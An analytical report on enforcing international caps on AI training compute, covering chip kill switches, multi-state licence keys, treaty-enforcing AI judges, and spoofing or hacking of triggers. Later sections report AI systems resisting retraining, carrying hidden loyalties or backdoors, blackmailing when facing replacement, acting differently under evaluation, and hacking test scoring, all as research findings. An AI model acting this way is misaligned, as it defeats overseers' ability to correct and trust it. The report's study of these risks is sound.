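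The draft treaty is the least automatic of the three because it is designed mainly for chips that already exist. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors would also require hardware to stay powered off wherever they could not establish what it was doing. This rule could be stricter than an automatic penalty for a proven breach, since doubt would be enough to keep the chips off.

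The design by Petrie and colleagues is the most flexible. States could use the same hardware only to check compliance or also to enforce rules. An owner could lock its own chips into a rule that even it could not remove for a fixed period, and other states could verify the lock. This is very close to Schelling's idea of giving up a choice in front of an opponent. Two rivals could take turns locking small batches of chips so that neither had to commit everything first. If both also promised to renew each lock before it expired, a missed renewal would give the other side warning while the old lock still held.

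The idea began with David Dalrymple, a co-author of the report, who imagined chips that would enforce agreed rules without reporting anything to any authority. The report concludes that this version is probably infeasible, because a chip cannot observe what its user intends and nobody knows how to define a "safe" AI model precisely enough for a chip to recognise one. Counting operations is much easier to automate, but the count is only a rough measure of danger.

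### What engineers could build now

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. "Needs research" here means a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now |
| Limits on links, imposed by a data centre's equipment | Near-term |
| Compute meter on the chip | Needs research |
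| Off-switch built into the chip | Needs research |
| Remote disabling through licences | Needs research, and politically speculative |
| Limits on links, built into the chip | Speculative |
| Approval of training runs with several states' keys | Speculative |

The mechanisms that would do most to automate a penalty are therefore among the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a compute meter, and that enough of the new chips would come into use about four years later. If the firms started at the end of 2026, the meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

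The delay matters because old chips without meters would become more dangerous as training methods improved. Ansari also warns that governments can require such mechanisms only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips.

Firmware might be quicker. Petrie's earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), suggests that existing chips could support licences within a year if they had certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. But Intel's customers have little reason to attack their own equipment, whereas a government trying to break an AI cap would have reason to do so. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low.

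More than a year after the estimate for compute meters appeared, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards secure controls on chips. An agreement signed soon would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and power switches.

### Hospitals behind the same switch

Cutting the power to a data centre is the simplest way to shut it down, but also the least selective. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may also process a hospital's scans or a bank's payments, and those would stop too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI chips apart from other important computers, or unplugging only the AI servers. The draft treaty also asks members to keep them separate, although its authors concede that the inconvenience might outweigh the benefit.

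Separation would not solve the whole problem, because hospitals use AI chips too. The draft treaty could make it worse, since it may require small owners to move their chips into large monitored sites and use them remotely. Fewer sites are easier to inspect and switch off, but each one would serve more innocent users.

A fault in a licensing system could affect far more chips than a power cut could. If the licensing authority lost all its keys, every chip that depended on them would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted copies of the keys in widely separated places. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, mainly to limit the damage from theft. Separate keys could also limit the damage from accidents, provided that a hospital, for example, did not buy all its chips from one batch.

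Narrower limits would protect bystanders better. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could revert to a set of basic rules when its licence expired. Small clusters could keep working, as could programs the authorities had already approved, such as a particular medical model. But nobody could reliably correct these permissions later. A mistake in the rules might leave a permanent loophole, and an approved model might turn out to be dangerous.

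Enforcers could also slow the chips down. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would need about four months to reach 10^24 operations, but 100,000 would need 12 days. For a hospital that needed an answer within seconds, a chip at 1% speed might be as useless as one that had stopped.

A gradual slowdown might suit both purposes. If chips ran at half speed on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, the total work they did after the slowdown began would never exceed one day's work at full speed. A hospital would have a day or two to move urgent work elsewhere, and an accused state would have time to challenge a false alarm before its chips almost stopped. But for a very large cluster under a low cap, even one more day's work would be too much.

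### Splitting the keys among several states

Whoever controls the licences gains power over countries that have broken no rule. A government could threaten to withhold licences in a trade dispute or war. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, and notes that the IAEA, which AI proposals often use as a model, cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that licences could require signatures from several governments. The choice of rule matters a great deal, as an example with five keyholders shows:

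| Signatures needed to renew a licence | Who could stop the chips | Who could keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | Only all five together | Any one, including the violator |
| Three of five | Any three | Any three |
| All five | Any one | Only all five together |

Splitting the keys between the United States and China alone would not work. If one signature were enough, each could license its own chips. If both had to sign, either could stop the other's chips by refusing, and the other could retaliate the same day. Other states would also have to hold keys and be willing to refuse a superpower. A majority rule would prevent one state from shutting everyone down, but a violator with enough allies could keep its licences.

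According to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype of such a system or settled what should happen if a keyholder does not respond. If all five must sign and silence counts as refusal, a broken cable in one capital could stop chips around the world. If silence counts as consent, a government would again have to act in order to refuse. A majority rule with a few days' grace looks like the best compromise under a high cap, but under a low cap a violator might finish its run in that time.

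States could avoid the problem by using the hardware only to verify compliance. Petrie and colleagues point out that this would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. Governments would still have to decide whether to punish violations, a decision that automatic enforcement is meant to remove.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

In 2025 China showed how strongly a government may object to the mere possibility of foreign control. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules so that it could be sold in China. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it cited calls in Congress for tracking devices and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

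Nvidia denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips had no kill switches or backdoors, and should not have any. He argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

Outsiders could not easily check whether Nvidia's chips had a hidden off switch, and the builder of a doomsday machine would have the same difficulty proving that the machine had none. For future chips, Petrie and colleagues recommend publishing the full design and letting other states take apart samples to check that they match it. This would make a secret switch harder to hide and would let both sides inspect a switch they had agreed on.

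The calls in Congress that the regulator mentioned included the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one way to locate a chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

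A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of what it required differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional press release, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026) reports that the bill did not require manufacturers to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and that existing security practices could count towards compliance. Both accounts could be right if firms had to check where their chips were but could choose the method.

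The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, although the White House had not endorsed it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes an advocate of AI safety laws who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the final defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package.

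A location check could become an off-switch if a chip had to confirm its location with servers before it would run. Whoever operated the servers could then disable the chip by not answering. To guard against this, Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding each chip's identity from the servers and letting chips use servers run by several states. Without such protections, China would have good reason to distrust an American tracker, even if the tracker could not switch the chip off when Nvidia sold it.

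### Switching off the factories

A remote shutdown may already be possible for the machines that make the chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML, which builds the machines, had reportedly assured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely. Neither company has publicly demonstrated a remote shutdown.

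The purpose would be to leave an invader with factories that could not make advanced chips. An invader might cut the connection before anyone sent the shutdown command, but the machines also need frequent servicing and spare parts from ASML. Withholding these would work much like letting a licence expire, but more slowly.

Disabling the factories would be a very blunt penalty for exceeding an AI cap, because it would hurt Taiwan and every country that buys TSMC's chips. That harm makes the threat hard to believe as a response to anything less than a war or a catastrophe. The shutdown also would not stop the violator from using chips it already had.

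## Giving the decision to an AI system

A chip can count operations, but it cannot determine whether a training run is dangerous, or whether a developer has obeyed the letter of a cap while defeating its purpose. Under the arrangements described so far, a council, commission or government would decide these questions, and the accused state could lobby it or perhaps veto its decision. Some researchers suggest giving at least part of the job to an AI system, which could apply a broad rule much as a human judge does and might be harder to pressure.

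### Analyst, judge or enforcer

The risks depend on how much of the decision the AI system controls.

| Role | What the AI does | What people still decide | What a faulty or disloyal system could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Weighs the evidence and estimates how likely a breach is | Whether there was a breach, and what to do about it | Mislead the people who decide |
| Judge | Declares whether a state has broken the cap | How to carry out the penalty, and whether to, unless it follows by default | Condemn an innocent state or clear a violator |
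| Enforcer | Declares the breach and imposes the penalty, for example by withholding chip licences | Nothing, unless they have kept an override | Shut down a country's chips and refuse to restart them |

An AI analyst does little to make a threat credible, because a government that would rather not punish can ignore the analysis. An AI judge helps more if its finding of a violation triggers sanctions by default, as an accusation did under the Iran snapback. An AI enforcer, like the robot police in *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, can impose the punishment without any government acting.

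In practice, an analyst may turn into a judge. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, distinguish systems that could start a war on their own, for example by responding to a cyberattack, from systems that only advise leaders. They also worry about advisory systems, because automation bias may grow stronger when a system's fluent answers look like careful thought. Leaders who defer to the system may also feel that it bears the responsibility. If a council accepted its analyst's conclusion 99 times in 100, the analyst would in effect decide almost every case.

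### Proposals for a treaty AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether rival powers with advanced machines could unite under a treaty, and whether machines could help enforce it.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) why such an arrangement might last. Computers can store a detailed statement of an institution's aims in many places and repair damaged copies. AI staff could pursue those aims without dying, retiring or gradually changing their minds. The three argue that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's powers set it up and let it defend itself. They present this as something advanced AI would make possible, not as a recommendation.

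Such permanence would protect a treaty from a change of leader, which ruined the deterrent in *Death's End*. Permanence suits an AI cap less well, because the threshold has to keep falling as training methods improve. The treaty would need an amendment procedure, and a violator could lobby whoever controlled it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a jointly built treaty AI in much more detail. In both of its endings, American and Chinese AI systems design a common successor, Consensus-1. In the ending where the leading American company slows down, Consensus-1's main aim is to enforce a treaty, and this takes precedence over any later order or attempt to retrain it. Factories make chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI, and the two countries replace their old chips at the same pace while monitoring each other.

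Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that neither side would need to trust the other. If a country reneged after replacing 30% of its chips, the treaty AI would already control 30% of that country's infrastructure and would side with the other country. The reneging country could hide some data centres, but its own converted systems would be obliged to search for them.

This argument is weaker when one country has much more computing power than the other. For a rough calculation, suppose that chips measure strength and that each country has 100 units. A country that reneged after replacing 30% of its chips would control 70 units against 130. But in the story, the United States at one point has five times as much computing power as China. With 500 American units and 100 Chinese ones, the United States could renege at 30% and still control 350 units against 250. It would lose its advantage only after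 replacing 40% of its chips, so the weaker country should ask the stronger one to start first.

In both endings, Consensus-1 fails to serve at least one of the two governments faithfully. In one, it inherits the aims of the two AI systems that designed it and eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, China's AI secretly betrays its government, and the public treaty conceals from Beijing a bargain that the White House knows about. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a trustworthy version would be easy to build, but only once someone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend.

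The same team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it does recommend. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan describes a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040 and keeps the process reversible. A treaty AI that ignored later orders would fit badly with that reversibility.

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi make a more modest proposal in *Treaty-Following AI*. Each state would use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which would follow the state's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Such an agent would restrain its own government without judging any other. The proposal builds on research into AI agents that obey the law. The first workshop on that subject, in August 2025, drew more than forty scholars (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following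 AI*).

Maas and Olasunkanmi fear that agents loyal only to their government would become "henchmen" that broke treaties whenever doing so helped that government, whether or not it had ordered them to. Other states could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach, so even an honest government would have more trouble getting others to believe its promises. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 3*, made a similar argument about a promise between two leading countries not to race. Maas and Olasunkanmi also cite experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

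Suppose that an official tells a treaty-following agent to schedule two training runs of 6 × 10^23 operations each, and that engineers plan to combine the two models afterwards. Under a cap of 10^24, the agent might reason as follows:

1. It notices that the plan might break the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant clause and considers the plausible readings. If the runs count separately, both are legal. If they count as one, the total is 1.2 × 10^24 and the plan is illegal.
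3. If the text does not settle the question, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of the treaty's arbitration body.
4. It estimates how likely the plan is to be a breach, and refuses if the risk is higher than the treaty allows.

Agents like this would make cheating harder as AI systems took over more of the work of building AI. A treaty could also require them to act against violators. For example, agents running a chip-licensing office could stop renewing a violator's licences even if their own government wanted to overlook the breach. But a government could give the forbidden work to people or to an unrestricted agent, so other states would have to check which agents it was using.

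### What an AI could add to a fixed rule

Only about one in three alarms from the single sensor described earlier was correct. Suppose an AI system then read the developer's purchase records and internal messages and found a pattern five times as common among violators as among innocent developers. The chance of a breach would rise from 32% to about 71%. A second, independent pattern of the same strength would raise it to 92%. Negotiators could not list every such pattern in advance, so a fixed rule would miss many. However, the factor of five is invented, and without real breaches to learn from, an AI system could not know the true figure.

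An AI judge could also handle cases the drafters did not foresee, such as the harmless protein model that a plain cap would forbid, by interpreting the cap according to its purpose. The evidence on whether AI systems have the legal skill for this is mixed. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, where students argue an imaginary case in international law. The entries scored from average to superior, with some close to perfect. The judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker. In a simulated war-crimes appeal, an older model, GPT-4o, followed precedent and was not swayed by a sympathetic portrait of the defendant, which was also how law students behaved, but not professional judges.

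The third advantage is secrecy. States may refuse inspections because an inspector who has seen a model's code cannot forget it. An AI judge could read the code on a sealed computer, report only "breach" or "no breach", and then have its memory erased. A thousand such answers would reveal at most 125 bytes of information, about as much as one sentence. Baker and colleagues say states would still have to build small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. But the accused state could hardly challenge a verdict given without reasons, and any explanation would reveal more information.

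### Programs that read each other's code

Two states might not need a common judge if each could see in advance how the other's AI would behave. *Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, models this possibility. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's code before it acts.

In the earlier example of a mutual cap, each state gained 4 units from its own breach. In the version where a cap was worthwhile, each lost 6 units from the other's breach. The table gives state A's result first.

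| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| **A breaches** | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

Each state gains by breaching, whatever the other does, so both breach and get −2, although both would prefer 0. Suppose instead that each submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, comply. Otherwise, breach." The two programs match, so both states comply. A state that submitted anything else would face a breach and could get no more than −2, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz showed that, in a single-round game, programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone.

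The program is brittle because one extra space in its text would make two well-meaning states breach. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld described a more robust one. It complies outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. The 5% chance of complying outright stops two such programs from simulating each other forever, and they always end up complying. A state that always breached against this program would average 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × (−2) = −1.7, worse than the 0 it would get by complying.

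Trained neural networks do not fit these models well. Training sets a network's billions of numerical weights, and nobody can reliably predict from them how the network will behave in a new situation. Comparing weights could prove that two states have the same network, but its behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools and evidence each state gives it. A simulation would have to reproduce all of these, and the network might behave differently if it detected that it was being simulated.

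In Tennenholtz's model, the program that a player submits is also the one that acts. A real government could show its rival one network and use another, or its officials could bypass the network and order the breach themselves. It could also refuse to show anything. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats offer to prove that China's AI is untrustworthy if they can examine its weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and decline, but they agree to run a set of American tests themselves. The AI passes, and the Americans wonder whether it sabotaged the tests.

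### Whether rivals could trust the same judge

A shared judge would avoid some of these difficulties. It could run on a few computers that both states guarded, and each state could check that its weights were the ones they had agreed on. They would still need to know how the judge would behave.

Each state would worry that the judge was secretly loyal to the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how a few insiders could give an AI a hidden loyalty and have it build successors with the same loyalty. The judge might acquire a hidden loyalty this way if one country's AI tools helped build it.

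Researchers have had some success in finding hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used to train such systems, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. This is encouraging for a jointly built judge, because both states would have full access, but an intelligence service would try harder than these researchers to hide a loyalty in the system.

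Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a secret trigger that nobody could feasibly find by testing its answers. A state would therefore want to watch the judge's training from the beginning and repeat parts of it. It could also give the judge pairs of cases that differ only in which country is accused. If no verdict changed in 3,000 pairs, the state could be 95% confident that country names alone changed fewer than one verdict in 1,000 in cases of that kind. The test would not expose a trigger activated only by a rare phrase.

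Even an impartial AI judge might apply the wrong rule. In experiments reported by Maas and Olasunkanmi, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models to identify customary international law, which arises from practices that states follow and accept as legally binding. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but further questioning showed that they had relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups. An AI judge's written reasons are therefore weak evidence of how it reached its verdict.

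The states also could not be sure that the judge would stay within its authority. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which leading models, acting as agents in a company, used blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or when the company's direction changed. They often did this despite direct orders not to. The situations were artificial, but a treaty AI would face real versions of them whenever the members amended the cap or installed a newer system. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated, so good results in such tests are less reassuring.

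Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. If so, a superintelligent treaty AI would be unavailable or untrustworthy when states most needed a cap. Solving alignment would remove part of the reason for the cap. The members could use a weaker system as the judge, but a violator's illegal AI might be able to fool it. In *AI 2027*, the American company leaves most of the monitoring of its newest AI to a much older one, which is outmatched.

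For now, the role of analyst is the easiest to defend, because people can check the evidence that the AI cites. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement, which would rule out an AI enforcer acting alone.

### Biased judges, human and artificial

Supporters of an AI judge can fairly reply that human judges are not neutral either. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo, 2005) found strong evidence that the court's judges favour the states that appoint them. The court can also be slow. It took more than two years to decide Nicaragua's case against the United States in the 1980s, whereas a large cluster could break the draft treaty's cap within days. Even an imperfect AI judge could improve on that treaty's Council, where the accused state could vote on its own case.

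But states have long experience of managing human bias. Each side can appoint some of the judges, so that their loyalties partly cancel out. Adding more copies of the same AI would not have this effect, because they would all tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent judges each erred in 10% of cases, a majority would be wrong in only 2.8%. Three identical copies of an AI with the same error rate, given the same evidence, could all be wrong together in 10%. A majority of three models from different companies would probably have an error rate between these two, since developers train them on much of the same text.

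### Bargaining with a judge that has discretion

A fixed trigger is useful as a commitment because excuses cannot change its response. If a judge can make exceptions for harmless cases, a violator has a reason to argue that its own case is harmless.

A judge can be somewhat open to persuasion and still deter. In the earlier game, a device punished 90% of breaches and 5% of innocent states, the penalty was 10 and a breach gained the violator 4. Let s be the chance that a guilty state talks its way out. The threat still works if

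(0.9 × (1 − s) − 0.05) × 10 > 4,

which holds as long as s is below 50%. An AI judge that cleared one violator in five would therefore still deter, and its discretion might spare some innocent states.

Each state would want a copy of the AI judge to examine before trusting it. A state planning a breach could privately test thousands of cover stories on its copy and go ahead only when it found one that worked. Its chance of escape might then be far above 50%, even if the judge had done well in ordinary tests. Allowing access only at a jointly guarded site and recording every question would make this harder, but it would also make it harder to search the judge for hidden loyalties.

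The judge's goal also matters. An AI that weighed the consequences of each penalty would let the violator go whenever punishment did more harm than good, as the enforcer did in the original game. Punishment would be reliable if the AI ignored consequences, but it would then also impose a ruinous penalty during a crisis when every government wanted to wait.

The members could avoid much of this by giving the AI judge discretion over the facts but not over the penalty. The AI would decide, for example, whether two training runs were really one, and the treaty would set the penalty for each size of breach in advance. A violator could still dispute the finding, but it could not trade concessions for a lighter penalty. If the penalties started small, a majority of the other members could have several days to overturn a mistaken finding before it did much harm.

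## Hidden, forged and planted evidence

Faulty equipment causes false alarms, but a government may also cause one deliberately or prevent a true one. Spoofing means feeding the trigger false evidence to hide or invent a breach. Spoofing becomes more rewarding as the penalty depends more on a machine's reading and less on human judgement.

| Deceiver | What it gains | What it risks | What automation changes |
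|---|---|---|---|
| A violator that hides its breach | It finishes the forbidden run unpunished | Discovery, after which nobody will believe it made an honest mistake | It can study a fixed rule in advance, but cannot talk its way out afterwards |
| A rival or third party that frames an innocent state | Its competitor loses trade or computing power | Exposure, and a penalty if the treaty punishes forgery | The penalty may start before anyone exposes the forgery |
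| An intruder that takes over the trigger or off-switch | The power to impose the penalty or to block it | Retaliation, if somebody traces the intrusion | Whoever controls the machine controls the penalty |

### Hiding a breach

Concealment does not have to be perfect to make cheating worthwhile. In the earlier game, the trigger punished 90% of breaches, but a player would gain by cheating if easy concealment cut that figure to below 45%.

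Satellites would probably find an undisguised cluster of 10,000 H100s. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its chips, nobody can rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one near the upper end would be hard to conceal. A cluster of 100,000 could exceed even a cap of 10^27 operations in about four months, so a high cap protects less against a determined violator than it appears to.

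Tests in which nobody tries to fool a sensor are a poor guide to how it would perform against a violator who does. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested this software against an owner who is trying to disguise the work.

A violator can also learn from a fixed rule exactly what it has to hide, whereas a human council might act on something odd that the drafters did not list. Keeping the rule secret would not help much, since states can hardly agree to a limit they do not know. The members could instead publish the rule and choose inspection dates at random. If each declared site had a 20% chance of a visit every month, a six-month run would have a 74% chance of at least one visit, but a one-day run would probably fall between visits.

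Even after inspectors find the evidence, a violator may dispute what it means. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. DeSutter (2009), who had run the US State Department's verification bureau, writes that the Soviet Union did not tell American negotiators about SS-23 missiles that later turned up in countries allied with it. The United States accused the Soviet Union of negotiating in bad faith, but that did not settle which country "possessed" the missiles. The same question could arise under an AI cap if a state trained a forbidden model in an ally's data centre. A trigger would need a rule for which of the two states to penalise.

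### Framing an innocent state

In February 2003, the United States gave the IAEA documents suggesting that Niger had planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. According to the CIA's *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a foreign government had supplied the documents, and the United States had told the IAEA of its doubts about them. VOA reported that inspectors compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government, and discussed the charges with Iraq. On 7 March, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The CIA memo, written four days later, did not dispute his conclusion.

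The inspectors needed at most five weeks to expose the forgery. A penalty with a 30-day delay, like the Iran snapback, might have left them just enough time, while an immediate one would have hit Iraq first. Despite the exposure, the United States still invaded Iraq later that month, though it had also given other reasons for the war.

Automation can give a state much more to gain from framing a competitor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival gains 2 units when sanctions hit an innocent competitor. If a council examines the evidence first, a forgery might lead to sanctions one time in ten, for an average gain of 0.2. If sanctions start as soon as the trigger fires, and a forgery sets it off six times in ten, the average gain is 1.2. If the forger has a 10% chance of being traced, the penalty needed to deter forgery is just over 2 in the first case and more than 12 in the second.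 The rival would gain less if the members lifted the sanctions soon after discovering the forgery.

Framing also weakens the deterrent. Let x be the chance that somebody successfully frames a given state. The state's own behaviour then makes a difference only when nobody frames it. With the earlier penalty of 10, gain of 4 and false-alarm rate of 5%, the threat therefore deters a breach as long as

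(1 − x) × (0.9 − 0.05) × 10 > 4,

which holds until x reaches about 53%.

The treaty would stop being worth having long before that. In the version of the game where a mutual cap worked, the cap was worth 2 units to each state before false alarms, and each percentage point in the false alarm rate reduced that by 0.13 units on average. If x were only 11%, an innocent state's chance of a penalty would rise from 5% to about 15%, which would cancel the whole benefit. Governments that expected even occasional framing might therefore refuse to join, although the threat would still work on those that joined.

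### Taking over the machine

Schwartz and Horowitz warn that an intruder could hack an automated nuclear system to start a war between its enemies, or to stop one of them from retaliating against a first strike. Under an AI cap, an intruder could likewise trigger sanctions between two rivals, and a violator could disable the trigger before starting its run. Speed makes this worse because people may have no time to notice. In the 2010 "flash crash", which Schwartz and Horowitz mention, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, and chips could also be turned back on after a false shutdown, but by then a hospital that depended on them might have had to turn patients away.

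An off-switch would also attract intruders who did not care about the cap. A state at war could use it to shut down its enemy's AI systems, and a criminal gang could demand a ransom for not using it.

An undetected takeover may be the most damaging kind. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* notes that attacks on nuclear command systems give states reasons to misrepresent the balance of power. An attacker that has secretly disabled its opponent's system cannot reveal this without prompting a repair. If a violator disabled the trigger for an AI cap, the other members might keep relying on a threat the violator knew was empty.

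Besides governments and criminals, an AI system under a cap might attack the equipment that monitors it, even if nobody had told it to. In 2026, AI agents broke into real systems during tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in one case the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked.

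### War games with a weapon against the command system

Governments keep attacks on one another's command systems secret, so researchers have little evidence about how tempting such attacks are. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied the question with a series of war games. The 580 players, in 115 teams, played at sites including military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half were senior professionals. Roughly one in six had expertise in nuclear weapons, and a similar share had expertise in cyber operations.

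Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers assigned teams at random to four groups. One group had cyber access to the neighbour's nuclear command system, and another learned that the neighbour had such access to theirs. A third group was in both positions and a fourth in neither. According to the briefing, an attack would probably succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons, but nobody knew for how long.

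In the first scenario, 45% of the teams that had access and were not vulnerable themselves used it. Among teams that were also vulnerable, the share was about half as large. The threat of invasion and nuclear war removed most of this caution:

| Team's position | Attacked the command system in the second scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Had access, not vulnerable | 82% | 21% |
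| Had access, also vulnerable | 92% | 11% |
| Had no access | Just over 30% put such an attack in their plans anyway | None |

Players most often said they had attacked to limit the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Many also thought a cyberattack was less likely than other options to escalate the crisis, partly because it was covert. Players seem to have been overconfident, since they tended to trust their own weapon more than they feared the neighbour's, even though the briefing described both in almost the same uncertain terms.

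Teams were therefore strongly tempted to attack, and their own vulnerability to the same attack restrained them only while the crisis was mild. This suggests that two powers under an AI cap might leave each other's triggers alone in ordinary times but attack them when each feared that the other was about to gain a decisive lead.

The games probably overstate the danger for smaller disputes. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be, and no live opponent responded to the teams' moves. A cabinet expecting a nuclear attack also has much more reason to disable an enemy's command system than a government facing a tariff has to disable its trigger. The first scenario is closer to a tariff dispute, and most teams with access held back in it.

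Vulnerable teams sometimes responded by automating their own forces or letting junior commanders launch. One team planned to publicise "dead hand orders". Governments that feared a takeover of an AI trigger might similarly remove the human override so that nobody could misuse it. But this would make an intruder who got in harder to stop.

### Sensors with different owners

Sensors are more work to fool if several states own them and build them differently. But the number of sensors that must agree matters as much as the number installed. Suppose a deceiver has a 30% chance of fooling each sensor, and fooling one does not make the others easier to fool.

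| Rule for starting the penalty | Chance of hiding a breach | Chance of framing an innocent state |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two sensors report a breach | 51% | 9% |
| Either of two sensors reports a breach | 9% | 51% |
| At least two of three sensors report a breach | 22% | 22% |

Requiring both sensors to agree protects the innocent but helps a violator, which has to fool only one. As with honest errors, a reading from any one sensor could be enough to send inspectors, while a penalty could require two of three sensors to agree. None of this would help if all the readings passed through one computer that an intruder could take over. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command or information systems can give an opponent a reason to escalate deliberately. In an earlier study, she, Schechter and Shaffer recommended spreading such systems over more nodes and connections.

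According to the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*, the nuclear test-ban organisation shares readings from its earthquake and radiation sensors with its member states, so they do not have to rely on an accuser's summary.

Treaties can protect the sensors as well. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes arms agreements in which states promise not to interfere with one another's monitoring or deliberately hide what the monitoring is meant to check. They keep the right to block spying on unrelated matters, and vague wording leaves room for dispute over which monitoring is protected. An AI developer has real commercial secrets to protect, so an agreement would have to list the sensors it must not interfere with.

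### Signed records

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, considers the case where one state hosts a sensor, another relies on its readings, and each expects the other to cheat. It proposes that each state add its own authentication to the data. To verify an AI cap, the United States and China could each seal a small processor into the same power meter. Each processor would use its government's secret key to attach a code to every reading. Anyone who altered a reading would need both keys to make the codes match.

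Each state therefore needs to trust only the part it supplied, and neither can forge a record alone without being detected. The readings can stay open to everyone, and the paper claims that outside arbitrators can also verify that a record is genuine.

The paper calls this a complete technical solution, but that assumes people cheat only by altering the data. A signature proves that a reading came from the sensor and that nobody changed it afterwards. If somebody causes the sensor to record a false reading, that reading will still carry a valid signature.

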